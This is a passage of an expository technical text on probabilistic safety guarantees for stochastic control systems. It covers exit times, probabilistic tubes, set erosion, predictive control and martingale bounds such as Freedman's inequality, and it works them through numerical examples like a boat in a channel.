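If the system will eventually leave the region, it is useful to ask how long it takes to do so. Freidlin and Wentzell (2012), in *Stability Under Random Perturbations*, propose this exit time as the measure of stability for a system that is destroyed when it leaves a neighbourhood of its equilibrium. Their theory, which dates from around 1970, gives the main term of the exit time when the noise is weak.

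Take a system dX = b(X) dt + ε dW that, without noise, returns to an equilibrium from anywhere in the safe set. To follow some other path φ, the system needs noise to supply the difference between the path's velocity φ′ and the drift b(φ). Over a short time Δt, the Gaussian density of the required noise is proportional to exp(−(φ′ − b)²Δt/(2ε²)). Noise in separate intervals is independent, so these factors multiply. Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, obtains in this way the probability of staying close to the path, which is roughly exp(−S/ε²) with

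S = ½ ∫ (φ′ − b(φ))² dt.

S measures how much the noise must push the system to produce the path, and it is zero only if the path follows the drift. Let V be the smallest S of any path from the equilibrium to the boundary, however long it takes. When ε is small, the path with the smallest S is so much more likely than the others that it determines the exponent in the escape probability. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) explains how the expected exit time follows. In a fixed stretch of time, the system has a chance of about exp(−V/ε²) of escaping. If it does not escape, it falls back towards the equilibrium, and the next stretch is almost independent of the last. The expected number of stretches before escape, and therefore the expected exit time, grows like exp(V/ε²).

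The system dX = −X dt + ε dW with safe set |x| ≤ 1 can serve as a worked case. Its drift is the downhill slope of the potential U(x) = x²/2, so it behaves like a ball in a bowl. A path from 0 to 1 costs

½ ∫ (φ′ + φ)² dt = ½ ∫ (φ′ − φ)² dt + 2 ∫ φφ′ dt.

The last term equals 1 for every such path, because 2φφ′ is the derivative of φ². The term before it is never negative, and it is zero when φ′ = φ, which describes the natural return to the middle, run backwards. That path takes infinitely long to leave 0, so V = 1 is a limit that paths of finite duration can approach but not reach. For a path at constant speed, the total is at least 1.08. In general, for a system that slides down a potential, V is twice the height it must climb, and here that height is ½.

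In one dimension, the expected exit time also has an exact integral formula, which can be used as a check. One unit of time is how long the drift alone would take to shrink the distance from the middle by a factor of 2.7.

| Noise ε | exp(V/ε²) | Exact expected exit time from the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 27 |
| 0.3 | 67,000 | 19,000 |
| 0.25 | 8.9 million | 2.0 million |
| 0.2 | 72 billion | 13 billion |

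Halving the noise from 0.5 to 0.25 lengthens the expected time from 27 units to two million. A Gaussian tail would suggest the same exponent, since in the long run X is Gaussian with variance ε²/2 and its tail at distance 1 falls off like exp(−1/ε²).

The table also shows that exp(V/ε²) is not a certificate, because it overstates the exit time by a factor of 2 in the top row and 5.5 in the bottom row. The theory determines only the exponent, and according to Yan, the missing factor in front of the exponential is usually the largest source of discrepancy at moderate noise. Kramers' law gives that factor for escapes over the smooth top of a potential barrier, but Berglund reports that it was not fully proved in several dimensions until 2004.

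For weak noise, once the system has had time to settle, the exit time has nearly an exponential distribution, so its mean also gives the exit probability over a finite period. A system that starts near the boundary may leave before it settles. With ε = 0.2, a system at 0.9 has about a 1% chance of leaving before it gets back to the middle, although its expected exit time is also about 13 billion. Hitczenko and Medvedev (2018), in *The Poincare map of randomly perturbed periodic motion*, find the same behaviour in discrete time. For a linear model of an oscillator observed once per cycle, the chance of leaving in a given cycle settles to a constant that is exponentially small in 1/ε².

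The theory also predicts where the system will leave the region. When noise is weak, it almost always leaves at the boundary point that requires the least action to reach. If the right edge in the example moved out to 1.2, the action required there would rise to 1.44, and at ε = 0.2 exits on the right would become tens of thousands of times rarer than exits on the left. Recovery speed is a less reliable guide to how likely a system is to stay. Yan describes a model of a consumer and its resource with two stable states, where the system recovers from small disturbances about twice as fast near one state as near the other. In simulation, it spends only about 36% of its time near the fast-recovering state.

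### The share of time spent outside

When exits are tolerable, as for the refrigerator, one wants to know how far the share of time outside over n steps can exceed its long-run value. If the steps were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would answer this. For a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends on the past only through the present state, *Hoeffding's lemma for Markov Chains and its applications to statistical learning* (2018) extends the inequality, and Kachaiev (2026), in *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains*, gives a shorter proof. For a chain that starts in its long-run distribution, the chance that the share exceeds its long-run value by η or more is at most

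exp(−2nη² (1 − λ)/(1 + λ)).

The number λ measures how slowly the chain's dependence on its current state fades. For any function of the state whose long-run average is zero, replacing the function with its expected value one step later multiplies its root-mean-square size by at most λ. The mixing condition is that λ is below 1. The slowest chain with a given λ repeats its present state with probability λ and otherwise draws a new one from the long-run distribution. Kachaiev recalls that such a chain shows that the factor (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) is the best possible.

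Both systems from the start of this section are chains of this kind. The scattered system has λ = 0, and the clustered one has λ ≈ 0.999, which divides the exponent by about 1,979. For 99% confidence that the share of steps outside the region stays below 2%, the bound requires about 23,000 steps for the scattered system and 46 million for the clustered one. Both numbers are conservative because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for how rare the exits are. The Chernoff argument with the exact distribution requires only about 1,200 steps for the scattered system.

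λ is hard to know in practice. Someone who watches the clustered system for 10,000 steps from a start inside has a 90% chance of seeing no exit, and could easily conclude that the system mixes quickly and is never outside. If a system doesn't start in its long-run distribution, the bound must also be multiplied by the largest ratio of the starting distribution to the long-run one. That ratio is only 1.01 for these two systems when they start inside, but it is usually infinite for a continuous system that starts at one known point, so the bound then applies only after the state has had time to spread out.

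Xue and Ong (2026), in *Quantitative Verification of Finite-Time Constrained Occupation Measures for Continuous-time Stochastic Systems*, bound the time spent in a region without assuming that the system mixes. They fix a target region inside the safe set and count the time O that the system spends there before the horizon T or its first exit from the safe set, whichever comes first. Their examples are tasks such as wireless charging, where time in the target is desirable, but the target could equally be a strip near the edge where an engine overheats. The bound is

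P(O ≥ m) ≤ e^(−θm) [v(x(0)) + (β/θ)(e^(θT) − 1)],

where θ > 0 and β ≥ 0 are constants and v is a nonnegative function of the state that is at least 1 in the target.

The proof uses the product of v and the weight exp(θ × time spent in the target so far). The weight grows only while the system is in the target. There, v must fall on average at a rate of at least θv − β, which offsets the growth of the weight except for the allowance β. Elsewhere the weight is constant, and v may rise on average at a rate of at most β. A further condition covers the edge of the safe set. Under these conditions, the expected product never exceeds the bracket in the bound. If the system accumulates a time m in the target, the product is at least e^(θm) at that moment, so Markov's inequality gives the result, as in the Chernoff argument but with accumulated time in place of distance.

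The bound falls exponentially as m grows if β is zero, but if β is positive, the term e^(θT) can outweigh that gain because m is never larger than T. In one of Xue and Ong's examples, the system spends at least 2 of 10 time units close to its equilibrium in 75.6% of simulated runs. The upper bound on this probability is 79.2% with θ = 10⁻⁵ and 100%, which is uninformative, with θ = 0.1. With θ = 10⁻⁵, the exponential weight never exceeds 1.0001, so it contributes almost nothing to the better bound. The other example has a probability of about 69%, so neither example tests the bound on rare events, where an exponential weight should matter most.

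## How far random shocks carry a system from its undisturbed path

Exit probabilities can be calculated exactly for the small examples so far, but not for most systems. A more general method starts by comparing two paths. The disturbed path X(k) is what the system does, and the undisturbed path x(k) is what it would do from the same start and with the same control inputs if the random shocks were zero. The deviation is the difference between them, e(k) = X(k) − x(k). If the size of the deviation stays below some radius with high probability, the system stays safe with at least that probability whenever its undisturbed path stays inside the safe set and at least that radius from the edge.

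### Linear systems

Suppose each step multiplies the state by a number L, applies a control input and adds a shock w(k). Subtracting the undisturbed update from the disturbed one cancels the control input and leaves e(k+1) = L e(k) + w(k), with e(0) = 0. Hence

e(k) = w(k−1) + L w(k−2) + L² w(k−3) + … + L^(k−1) w(0).

If the shocks are independent and each has variance proxy σ², the rule for weighted sums gives the deviation the proxy

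Ψ(k) = σ²(1 + L² + … + L^(2k−2)) = σ²(L^(2k) − 1)/(L² − 1),

or kσ² when L = 1. Correlated shocks can add up faster than this.

The first boat, which steers back by a tenth of its offset at each step, has L = 0.9, so Ψ(k) never exceeds σ²/0.19. Its undisturbed path stays in the middle of the channel, 8 metres from either bank. With the uniform distribution's exact proxy of 1/3, Ψ is at most 1.754, and the Chernoff bound for both sides gives

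P(|X(k)| ≥ 8) ≤ 2 exp(−64/(2 × 1.754)) ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁸

at any one step. An engineer who knows only the range of the gusts has to use Hoeffding's proxy of 1 and gets 0.0046. The proxy sits inside the exponent, so a factor of three in the proxy changes the bound by a factor of about 190,000. Over 1,000 steps, adding up the bounds gives 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ in the first case, which is the 1 in 40,000 mentioned earlier. In the second it gives 4.6, which guarantees nothing.

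Even the smaller figure is far above the true probability, because the gusts can carry this boat at most 10 metres and a Gaussian tail describes a bounded variable poorly near its limit. Using the uniform distribution's moment generating function in the Chernoff argument, with λ = 17, lowers the single-step bound to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. That calculation has to be redone for each distribution, whereas the Gaussian bound needs only the variance proxy.

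The table shows how much the deviation depends on L. The middle columns give the deviation scale √Ψ(k), and the last column gives the deviation if every shock had size σ and pushed in the same direction.

| L | Random shocks, 10 steps | Random shocks, 50 steps | All shocks aligned, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2σ | 2.3σ | 9.9σ |
| 1 | 3.2σ | 7.1σ | 50σ |
| 1.1 | 5.2σ | 256σ | 1,164σ |

At L = 0.9, the effects of old shocks fade and the scale levels off. At L = 1, every shock keeps its full size, and the scale grows like √k because shocks in opposite directions partly cancel. At L = 1.1, the first shock has grown 107-fold by step 50, and the scale grows by about 10% per step. No probability bound can give such a system a useful guarantee over many steps, so the controller has to reduce L first.

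Some engineers handle unbounded shocks by finding a size that no shock is likely to exceed, then assuming the worst sequence of shocks within that size. Liu and colleagues compare this method with their own bound in the paper on reachability. At L = 1, the worst-case radius grows like k, rather than √k as in their bound, because the worst-case method ignores the cancellation between shocks.

### Why the proof fails for nonlinear systems

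For a nonlinear system X(k+1) = f(X(k), u(k)) + w(k), the role of L passes to the Lipschitz constant, the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. The deviation now follows

e(k+1) = f(X(k), u(k)) − f(x(k), u(k)) + w(k).

The first two terms together are at most L times as long as e(k). The deviation is no longer a weighted sum of shocks, and its average need not be zero, so we cannot assume that the same proxy Ψ(k) applies.

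The system x(k+1) = 0.9|x(k)| + w(k), with the boat's uniform gusts and a start at 0, has Lipschitz constant 0.9, and its undisturbed path stays at 0. The first gust moves the state left or right with equal chance, but the absolute value then turns both moves into a move to the right. After two steps the mean deviation is 0.45 metres. A sub-Gaussian variable must have mean zero, so this deviation has no variance proxy. Its moment generating function is about 1 + 0.45λ for small λ, while the Gaussian bound exp(λ²σ²/2) has zero slope at λ = 0, so the bound fails for small positive λ whatever the value of σ².

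The older argument, which uses the expected squared deviation, avoids this problem because the squared deviation does not depend on direction. However, for a state with n coordinates, it gives a much larger radius, √(nΨ(k)/p).

### Averaging over directions

Liu, Jafarpour and Chen keep the exponential and remove the direction. They replace exp(λX) with

Φ(x) = the average of exp(λ⟨ℓ, x⟩) over all directions ℓ,

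where ℓ is a vector of length 1 and ⟨ℓ, x⟩ is the component of x along it. The expected value of Φ(X) is the averaged moment generating function, which Altschuler and Talwar had introduced in work on sampling algorithms. In one dimension there are only two directions, left and right, and Φ(x) is (exp(λx) + exp(−λx))/2, the hyperbolic cosine of λx.

Averaging has the same effect as rotating the deviation by a random angle or, in one dimension, choosing its sign by a fair coin flip. The rotation removes the mean without changing the length, and only the length matters for safety.

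The proof for L = 1 follows the expected value of Φ(e(k)) through one step at a time:

1. At the start the deviation is zero, so Φ = 1.
2. The update f cannot lengthen the deviation. Φ depends only on length and grows with it, so f cannot increase Φ.
3. The shock is independent of everything before it. For each direction ℓ, it multiplies the expected value of exp(λ⟨ℓ, e⟩) by at most exp(λ²σ²/2), and therefore it multiplies the average over directions by at most the same factor.
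4. After k steps, the expected value of Φ(e(k)) is at most exp(λ²kσ²/2).

This is the upper bound for a linear system with L = 1. For other values of L, Liu and colleagues divide all distances at step k by L^k. The rescaled system has Lipschitz constant 1 and shocks whose size changes from step to step. Undoing the scaling gives the bound exp(λ²Ψ(k)/2), with the same Ψ(k).

In one dimension, the bound now follows from Markov's inequality. Φ at distance r is at least exp(λr)/2, so the chance of a deviation of r or more is at most 2 exp(λ²Ψ(k)/2 − λr). Choosing the λ that minimizes this bound gives 2 exp(−r²/2Ψ(k)), the same bound as for the linear boat. The figure of 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ therefore also holds for the system with the absolute value, and for any steering rule with Lipschitz constant 0.9 that keeps an undisturbed boat in the middle.

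In n dimensions the theorem bounds the length of the deviation, written ‖X(k) − x(k)‖. At any single step, with probability at least 1 − p,

‖X(k) − x(k)‖ ≤ √(Ψ(k)(ε₁n + ε₂ ln(1/p))).

Here ε₁ = ln(1/(1 − ε²))/ε² and ε₂ = 2/ε², for any ε between 0 and 1. These constants come from Liu and colleagues' later paper on probabilistic tubes, which improved on their first version. With ε₂ held at 2.28, ε₁ falls from about 8.0 to 2.4.

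### Dimension, tightness and the choice of distance

The radius depends on the dimension n because random errors of about σ in each of n coordinates give a total error of length about σ√n. The theorem adds n to the logarithm of 1/p instead of multiplying it, so moderate dimensions increase the radius only a little when p is small. At p = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 15/16, the radius is 5.8√Ψ for one coordinate, 7.8√Ψ for the twelve coordinates of a simple drone and 16.5√Ψ for a hundred.

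Liu and colleagues call the bound tight, meaning that nobody can improve how it depends on n and p without assuming more than a Lipschitz constant and a variance proxy. Linear systems satisfy those assumptions, and for some of them the deviation grows as the bound does. Tightness here refers to the worst system in the class, so the bound can be very loose for a particular one.

Even a linear system can be an example. Suppose a vehicle has

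position(k+1) = 0.5 position(k) + 2 velocity(k)
velocity(k+1) = 0.5 velocity(k).

Both coordinates eventually shrink to zero from any starting point. But a vehicle at position 0 with velocity 1 moves to position 2 in one step, and the exact Lipschitz constant is 2.1. The formula therefore predicts that the deviation doubles at each step, which never happens.

Measuring distance differently solves this problem. If one unit of velocity counts as much as ten units of position, the same system has L = 0.61 and is contracting, but velocity shocks also count for ten times as much. Liu and colleagues note that the theorem also holds for such weighted distances, and they use one for a simulated fixed-wing aircraft. Finding a good weighting is much of the practical work.

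Their simulations support the growth rates more strongly than the guarantees for nonlinear systems. For a linear system with L = 0.93, they simulated ten million paths for each choice of n and p and found that the squared radius grew in proportion to n and to ln(1/p), as the theorem predicts. For the aircraft, they set p = 10⁻⁴ and simulated 2,000 paths of 200 steps, all of which stayed within the predicted region. But even if the true failure rate at a given step were 10⁻⁴, the expected number of failures at that step would be only 0.2 among 2,000 paths. They also estimated the aircraft's Lipschitz constants by simulation, so the theorem applies only if those estimates are high enough.

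### From one step to the whole path

Bounding the chance that a system ever leaves its safe region requires a probabilistic tube, a band around the undisturbed path that contains the entire disturbed path with probability at least 1 − p. The simplest way to construct one is with the union bound (Boole's inequality). In *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems*, Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024) allow a failure probability of p/K at each of K steps, which replaces ln(1/p) in the radius with ln(K/p).

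The radius grows slowly with the number of steps because that number enters the bound through a logarithm. For the boat at p = 10⁻⁶, the radius is 7.1 metres at a single late step and 8.7 metres over 1,000 steps, an increase of about a fifth. Since the banks are at 8 metres, the boat can be certified to stay between them for 1,000 steps with a failure probability of at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, but not 10⁻⁶.

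The union bound fails in continuous time because it would have to sum over infinitely many moments. Liu and colleagues instead use a supermartingale, a random process whose expected future value, given the past, is no higher than its present value. If such a process is never negative and starts at M(0), the chance that it ever reaches a level a is at most M(0)/a. This follows from applying Markov's inequality again, this time to the process stopped when it first reaches a, because its expected value still cannot exceed M(0).

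Φ(e(k)) is not a supermartingale, since each shock can raise its expected value by the factor exp(λ²σ²/2). For L = 1 and a horizon of K steps, one can multiply it by a weight that falls at the same rate:

M(k) = Φ(e(k)) exp(λ²σ²(K − k)/2).

This product is a supermartingale that starts at exp(λ²σ²K/2). If the deviation reaches r, the product is then at least Φ at distance r, because the weight never drops below 1. When L = 1, the probability of reaching r at any step within the horizon is therefore at most exp(λ²σ²K/2) divided by that value of Φ, which is the same bound as for step K alone.

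By the reflection principle, Brownian motion that has reached a level r is as likely to finish above r as below it, so the chance of ever reaching r is only twice the chance of finishing above it. For a boat that drifts without steering for 100 steps, the one-in-a-million radius at the last step was 31.1 metres. The supermartingale bound extends the same radius to all 100 steps, while the union bound requires 35.7 metres at the end. The union-bound tube is narrower until step 75 because it widens gradually, while the supermartingale tube has constant width.

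For general L, the supermartingale tube has radius

r(k) = σL^(k−1) √((L^(−2K) − 1)/(L^(−2) − 1)) √(ε₁n + ε₂ ln(1/p)).

The tube paper prints L^k instead of L^(k−1). That cannot be right for contracting systems (L < 1), because after one step with K = 1 the deviation is a single shock, whose scale should be σ, not Lσ. The error is harmless for L ≥ 1, the case for which Liu and colleagues recommend the formula, because it only widens the tube.

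A worse problem when L < 1 is that the formula's tube is far too wide at early steps. For L = 0.9 and 50 steps, the formula's deviation scale is about 400σ at step 1, when only one shock of scale σ has struck. The tube is this wide because the rescaling that made L equal to 1 greatly magnifies late shocks, and the supermartingale has to cover all of them from the start.

### Splitting the horizon

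Liu and colleagues fix this for contracting systems by dividing the horizon into short blocks. At the start of each block, the single-time theorem bounds the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed paths. They then start a new undisturbed path from the system's actual state and use the supermartingale to bound how far the system strays from it during the block. Because the system contracts, the old and new undisturbed paths cannot move apart. The deviation from the original path during the block is therefore at most the sum of the two bounds, and a union bound over the blocks covers the whole horizon.

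In continuous time, a contraction rate c means that the distance between two undisturbed paths after time t is at most e^(ct) times its initial value, so c is negative for a contracting system. One example has c = −0.5, a horizon T = 10 and blocks of length 0.05. The dominant factor in the supermartingale tube is e^(−cT) = 148.4, and the corresponding terms after splitting come to 3.32, though these factors are not the radii. For one coordinate and p = 0.001, the radius of the supermartingale tube falls from 579σ at the start to 3.9σ at the end, whereas the radius of the split tube grows from 1.2σ to 6.4σ. Splitting makes the tube somewhat wider at the end but keeps it narrow enough to be useful the rest of the time.

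In discrete time the shortest possible block is one step, which reduces the method to the union bound. Liu and colleagues find this is often close to the best choice. In their examples with p = 0.01, the best block length is 1 step for L = 0.99 and 19 steps for L = 0.9999. For the boat, with L = 0.9, the union bound is the sensible method.

They describe the tubes as a counterpart to Freidlin–Wentzell theory that holds at any noise level, not only in the weak-noise limit. The tubes also give true upper bounds on the chance of straying from the undisturbed path, but they do not identify the most likely route out.

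### Eroding the safe set

Once there is a tube, the remaining problem is deterministic. At each step k, set erosion shrinks the safe set C by the tube's radius r(k), leaving only the states at least r(k) inside the boundary. If the undisturbed path stays in the shrunken set for K steps, the disturbed path stays in C for those steps with probability at least 1 − p. This is because, with that probability, the two paths are never more than r(k) apart, and every state within r(k) of a state in the shrunken set belongs to C.

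With 1,000 steps and p = 10⁻⁴, the radius of the union-bound tube grows from 3.3 metres at step 1 to 7.7 metres. If the boat starts 2 metres from the middle, its undisturbed distance at step k is 2 × 0.9^k metres. The sum of this distance and the tube radius never exceeds 7.94 metres, which is within the 8-metre limit, so the certificate succeeds. If the boat starts at 3 metres, the sum passes 8 metres at step 6 and the certificate fails, although the boat may still be safe. The bound is loose at step 1, where the radius is 3.3 metres even though one gust can move the boat at most a metre.

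Eroding the safe set lets an engineer keep using tools built for systems without random noise. It can also handle a second disturbance of limited size and unknown statistics, such as a steady wind. The engineer adds that disturbance to the noise-free system and checks that the system stays in the shrunken set even in the worst case, while the tube covers the random shocks. For a robot among obstacles, shrinking the safe set means drawing the obstacles larger.

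The method fails when the tube is wider than the free space, because nothing remains after erosion, so the tube's dependence on p matters in practice. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of p on a chain of three masses joined by springs and dampers, using a controller that Köhler and Zeilinger had designed with a tube from Markov's inequality. With that tube, the controller found no permitted plan for any p below 0.04. With the Gaussian-tail tube, it found plans at p = 0.002, and all 3,000 simulated paths met the constraints. If the true failure rate were 0.002, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 runs would be only about 0.25%, so the simulation is evidence that the rate is lower.

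In their 2024 erosion paper, Liu and colleagues compare their bound with an earlier one by Cosner and colleagues, who track the safety margin instead of the deviation. The test system is x(k+1) = 0.99x(k) + w(k), with Gaussian shocks of variance 0.001 and safe set |x| ≤ R. Over 100 and 200 steps, Liu and colleagues get a failure probability much closer to the result of three million simulated paths than the earlier bound does, except where R is so small that no useful guarantee exists. The comparison suits their method because the system is linear and the undisturbed path sits at the centre of the safe set.

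In their second test, a unicycle, a vehicle that moves forward and turns, steers past three obstacles with p = 10⁻⁴. They enlarged the obstacles by the largest tube radius and used an existing program, FOSSIL, to find a barrier certificate for the undisturbed system. This certificate is a function whose values show that no undisturbed path can reach the enlarged obstacles. All 20,000 simulated paths with noise avoided the original obstacles. If the failure rate were exactly 10⁻⁴, 20,000 paths would still produce no failures about 13% of the time.

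### Controllers that replan

So far the control inputs could have been fixed in advance, but model predictive control chooses them as the system runs. The controller plans several steps ahead, applies the first input of its plan, observes the new state and plans again. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Ma and Chen, 2025) combines this with set erosion. Its controller calculates the cost of a plan from the actual state but requires the undisturbed path to remain in the shrunken set, and it applies each chosen input to both the actual and the undisturbed system.

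Liu and colleagues show that when the controller replans, the tube should use the Lipschitz constant L of the system without the controller. Earlier work had left the choice of constant open. The choice matters because replanning makes the input depend on the disturbed state, so the system with its controller may have a very different Lipschitz constant. The disturbed and undisturbed paths receive the same input u(k), so the deviation still grows through f(X(k), u(k)) − f(x(k), u(k)), however the controller chose u(k). The averaging proof requires only that the next shock is independent of that choice.

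Replanning therefore does not narrow the tube. The current makes the second boat's offset grow by a fifth at each step. If the replanning controller does all the steering, the tube must be computed with L = 1.2, and after 50 steps the deviation scale is about 13,700σ. If the rule u = −0.4x is built into the boat and the planner only adds corrections, L is 0.8 and the scale stays below 1.7σ. Liu and colleagues recommend such a built-in stabilizing rule when L is too large. In their tests, the estimated L with such a rule was 0.96 for a unicycle and 0.9985 for a planar quadrotor.

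If the running cost changes at most in proportion to the change in the state, L also determines how fast the bound on the extra expected cost from noise grows with the number of steps T. The bound grows exponentially if L > 1, like T^(3/2) if L = 1, and in proportion to T if L < 1. The average extra cost per step stays bounded only if L < 1. In each test, all 1,000 simulated paths stayed safe at p = 0.001, which would happen 37% of the time if the failure rate were exactly 0.001.

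### Contraction rates that change along the path

A constant L or c must hold throughout the run, so the least stable moment determines its value. Under a feedback rule designed around a planned manoeuvre, the system may contract strongly at some moments and weakly at others, and the best weighting of the coordinates also changes. *Concentration of Stochastic System Trajectories with Time-varying Contraction Conditions* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends the single-time bound, the supermartingale tube and the split tube to rates and weightings that vary with time. In the formulas, the integral of c over time replaces ct.

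The result has been applied to a simulated aircraft that takes off and lands vertically, moving in two dimensions for 2.5 seconds among three obstacles. At p = 10⁻⁴, the tube's radius in position is at most 0.54, while the older method based on expected squared distance gives a bound above 10. None of 10,000 simulated flights hit an obstacle. However, the contraction rate was estimated by sampling states, so the stated 99.99% probability depends on the samples having included the least stable states.

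Besides avoiding obstacles, a robot may have to visit one place before another or arrive by a deadline. Engineers write such tasks in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the task harder by enlarging every obstacle and shrinking every goal. If the undisturbed path completes the harder task, the disturbed path completes the original one with probability at least 1 − p. One tube is enough for the whole task, however many conditions it has, because they all hold whenever the disturbed path stays inside the tube.

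Planning then becomes circular, because the planner needs the tube's width to know how much to erode the safe region, the width depends on the feedback rule, and the designer builds the feedback rule around the plan. Ma and colleagues alternate between the steps until the width assumed in planning is at least the width the finished controller guarantees. The designer can instead fix a contraction rate beforehand and accept a wider tube, if a feedback rule with that rate exists.

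A real four-legged robot using the method also completed its task in all 50 trials. Fifty successes rule out a failure rate above about 6% with 95% confidence. The much stronger figure of 99.99% depends on the proof and its assumptions about the robot and the noise.

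## Bounds that follow the safety margin step by step

A probabilistic tube bounds how far the whole state strays from its undisturbed path. It is often simpler to track a single number, the safety margin h. For a boat drifting beside a long bank, h is the distance to the bank. The chance that h ever becomes negative depends on how much it falls on average at each step and how far a random disturbance can push it below that average. An engineer who can bound both doesn't need an undisturbed path or a Lipschitz constant.

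### Martingales and barrier conditions

A martingale is a random process whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is the usual example. The supermartingales of the previous section correspond to games that favour the house. An unsteered boat's position is a martingale if each gust has mean zero given the past. The gusts need not be independent, and their strength may depend on where the boat is.

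Write h(k) for the margin at step k. Cosner and colleagues work with two conditions on its expected next value:

E[h(k+1) | past] ≥ α h(k), with α between 0 and 1,

E[h(k+1) | past] ≥ h(k) − c, with c ≥ 0.

The first, the discrete-time barrier condition, lets the margin shrink on average by a fixed fraction per step. The second lets it shrink by a fixed amount c.

A controller can enforce the barrier condition with a safety filter. If the ordinary controller proposes an input that violates the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest input that satisfies it. With α = 0.9, a vehicle 50 metres from a wall may approach it by at most 5 metres per step on average, and a vehicle 1 metre away by at most 10 centimetres.

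### Ville's inequality

The previous section used the fact that a nonnegative supermartingale starting at M(0) has probability at most M(0)/a of ever reaching the level a. Jean Ville published this result, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939. For a gambler, it means that choosing when to quit cannot make an unfavourable game profitable on average.

The safety margin has to be turned upside down before the inequality applies, because the danger is that it falls. This requires a ceiling B that h never exceeds. For the condition with a fixed loss, let

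W(k) = B − h(k) + c(K − k).

W is never negative up to the horizon K. It is a supermartingale, because B − h(k) rises by at most c per step on average while the last term falls by c. If h becomes negative, W exceeds B. Ville's inequality therefore gives

exit probability ≤ W(0)/B = 1 − (h(0) − cK)/B.

Under the barrier condition, the same argument gives 1 − α^K h(0)/B.

Suppose the margin starts at 30 metres, is not expected to shrink at any step, and cannot exceed 40 metres. The bound on the probability of leaving the safe region is then 0.25 for any number of steps. No better bound follows from these assumptions alone, because they allow a system whose margin jumps in one step to 40 metres with probability just over 3/4 and otherwise to just below zero.

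The ceiling also causes a problem, because a margin that is at its ceiling and has no expected loss cannot move. It cannot rise, and any chance of a fall would lower its average. But gusts would still move a boat. One can cap the boat's margin by counting every distance above 40 metres as 40, but at the cap only gusts towards the bank change the margin. Gusts uniform on [−1, 1] lower it from the cap by 0.25 metres per step on average. With c = 0.25 and 90 steps, Ville's bound rises to 0.81.

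### Azuma–Hoeffding

Limiting the size of each step removes the need for a ceiling. If the next margin always lies within b of its expected value given the past, then the shortfall, the amount by which it falls below that value, has mean zero given the past and lies in an interval of width 2b. By Hoeffding's lemma, the shortfall's variance proxy is at most b².

Let M(k) be the sum of the first k shortfalls, which is a martingale, and let λ > 0. The process

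S(k) = exp(λM(k) − kλ²b²/2)

is a supermartingale that starts at 1, because each shortfall multiplies the expected exponential by at most exp(λ²b²/2) and the second term cancels that factor. If there is no expected loss, the margin can become negative only after M has reached h(0). At that moment S is at least exp(λh(0) − Kλ²b²/2), so Ville's inequality bounds the exit probability by the reciprocal of this number. The best choice, λ = h(0)/(Kb²), gives the Azuma–Hoeffding bound

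exit probability ≤ exp(−h(0)²/(2Kb²)).

This is the Chernoff argument from the first section, with Ville's inequality in place of Markov's. The bound now holds for the whole path rather than for one step, and the shocks no longer have to be independent.

For a boat 30 metres from the bank, with gusts of at most a metre and 90 steps, the bound is exp(−5), or 0.0067.

### Freedman's inequality

The Azuma–Hoeffding bound uses only the largest possible disturbance. David Freedman's 1975 inequality also uses the typical size, as measured by the variance. Cosner and colleagues apply it to the safety margin, assuming that at each step, given the past, the margin falls at most b below its expected value and has variance at most s². Upward jumps can be any size as long as the variance stays within this limit.

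Let D be one shortfall divided by b, so D is at most 1. The proof for a margin with no expected loss has four steps.

1. For any γ > 0 and D ≤ 1, exp(γD) ≤ 1 + γD + D²g, where g = e^γ − 1 − γ. This holds because (e^(γD) − 1 − γD)/D² increases with D and equals g at D = 1.
2. Take the average. The term γD vanishes, so the expected exponential is at most 1 + g s²/b², which is at most exp(g s²/b²).
3. Let V = Ks²/b² and r = h(0)/b. The argument used for Azuma–Hoeffding now bounds the exit probability by exp(gV − γr).
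4. Choose γ = ln(1 + r/V), which makes this smallest.

The result is

exit probability ≤ (V/(V + r))^(V + r) e^r.

Only the unpredictable part of the change in the margin counts towards the variance. When a controller swerves away from an obstacle, the margin changes a lot, but that change is planned, and the shortfall measures only the departure from the expected value.

For the drifting boat, s² = 1/3 and b = 1, so V and r are both 30. The bound is then 2^(−60) e^30, about 9 × 10⁻⁶. The table gives the bounds over 90 steps for several starting margins. The last column is the Gaussian-tail bound exp(−h(0)²/(2Ks²)), which is valid here because a uniform gust's variance proxy equals its variance.

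| Starting margin | Ville, ceiling 40 | Azuma–Hoeffding | Freedman | Gaussian tail, proxy 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.0039 | 0.0013 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.0067 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 60 | not applicable | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8.8 × 10⁻²⁷ |

For uniform gusts and a margin of 30, the true exit probability is roughly 2 in 100 million, so Freedman's bound is several hundred times too high, but still about 700 times lower than the Azuma–Hoeffding bound. That advantage depends on a variance well below b². If every gust were exactly +1 or −1, the variance would be 1, and Freedman's bound would be 0.011, slightly worse than Azuma–Hoeffding's 0.0067.

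Cosner and colleagues prove that Freedman's bound is lower than Ville's if h(0)b is at least Ks² and the margin starts at least 2.6b below the ceiling. The starting margin of 30 only just meets the first condition. Freedman's bound is also lower for starting margins of 10 and 20, which don't meet it.

### When the tail stops being Gaussian

The logarithm of Freedman's bound is

r − (V + r) ln(1 + r/V) = −r²/(2V) + r³/(6V²) − …

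When r is well below V, the first term on the right dominates and the bound is close to exp(−h(0)²/(2Ks²)), a Gaussian tail with the true variance. When r is well above V, the logarithm of the bound is roughly −r(ln(r/V) − 1), which falls only slightly faster than linearly in r. The last two columns of the table therefore agree at a margin of 10 but differ by a factor of more than a billion at 60.

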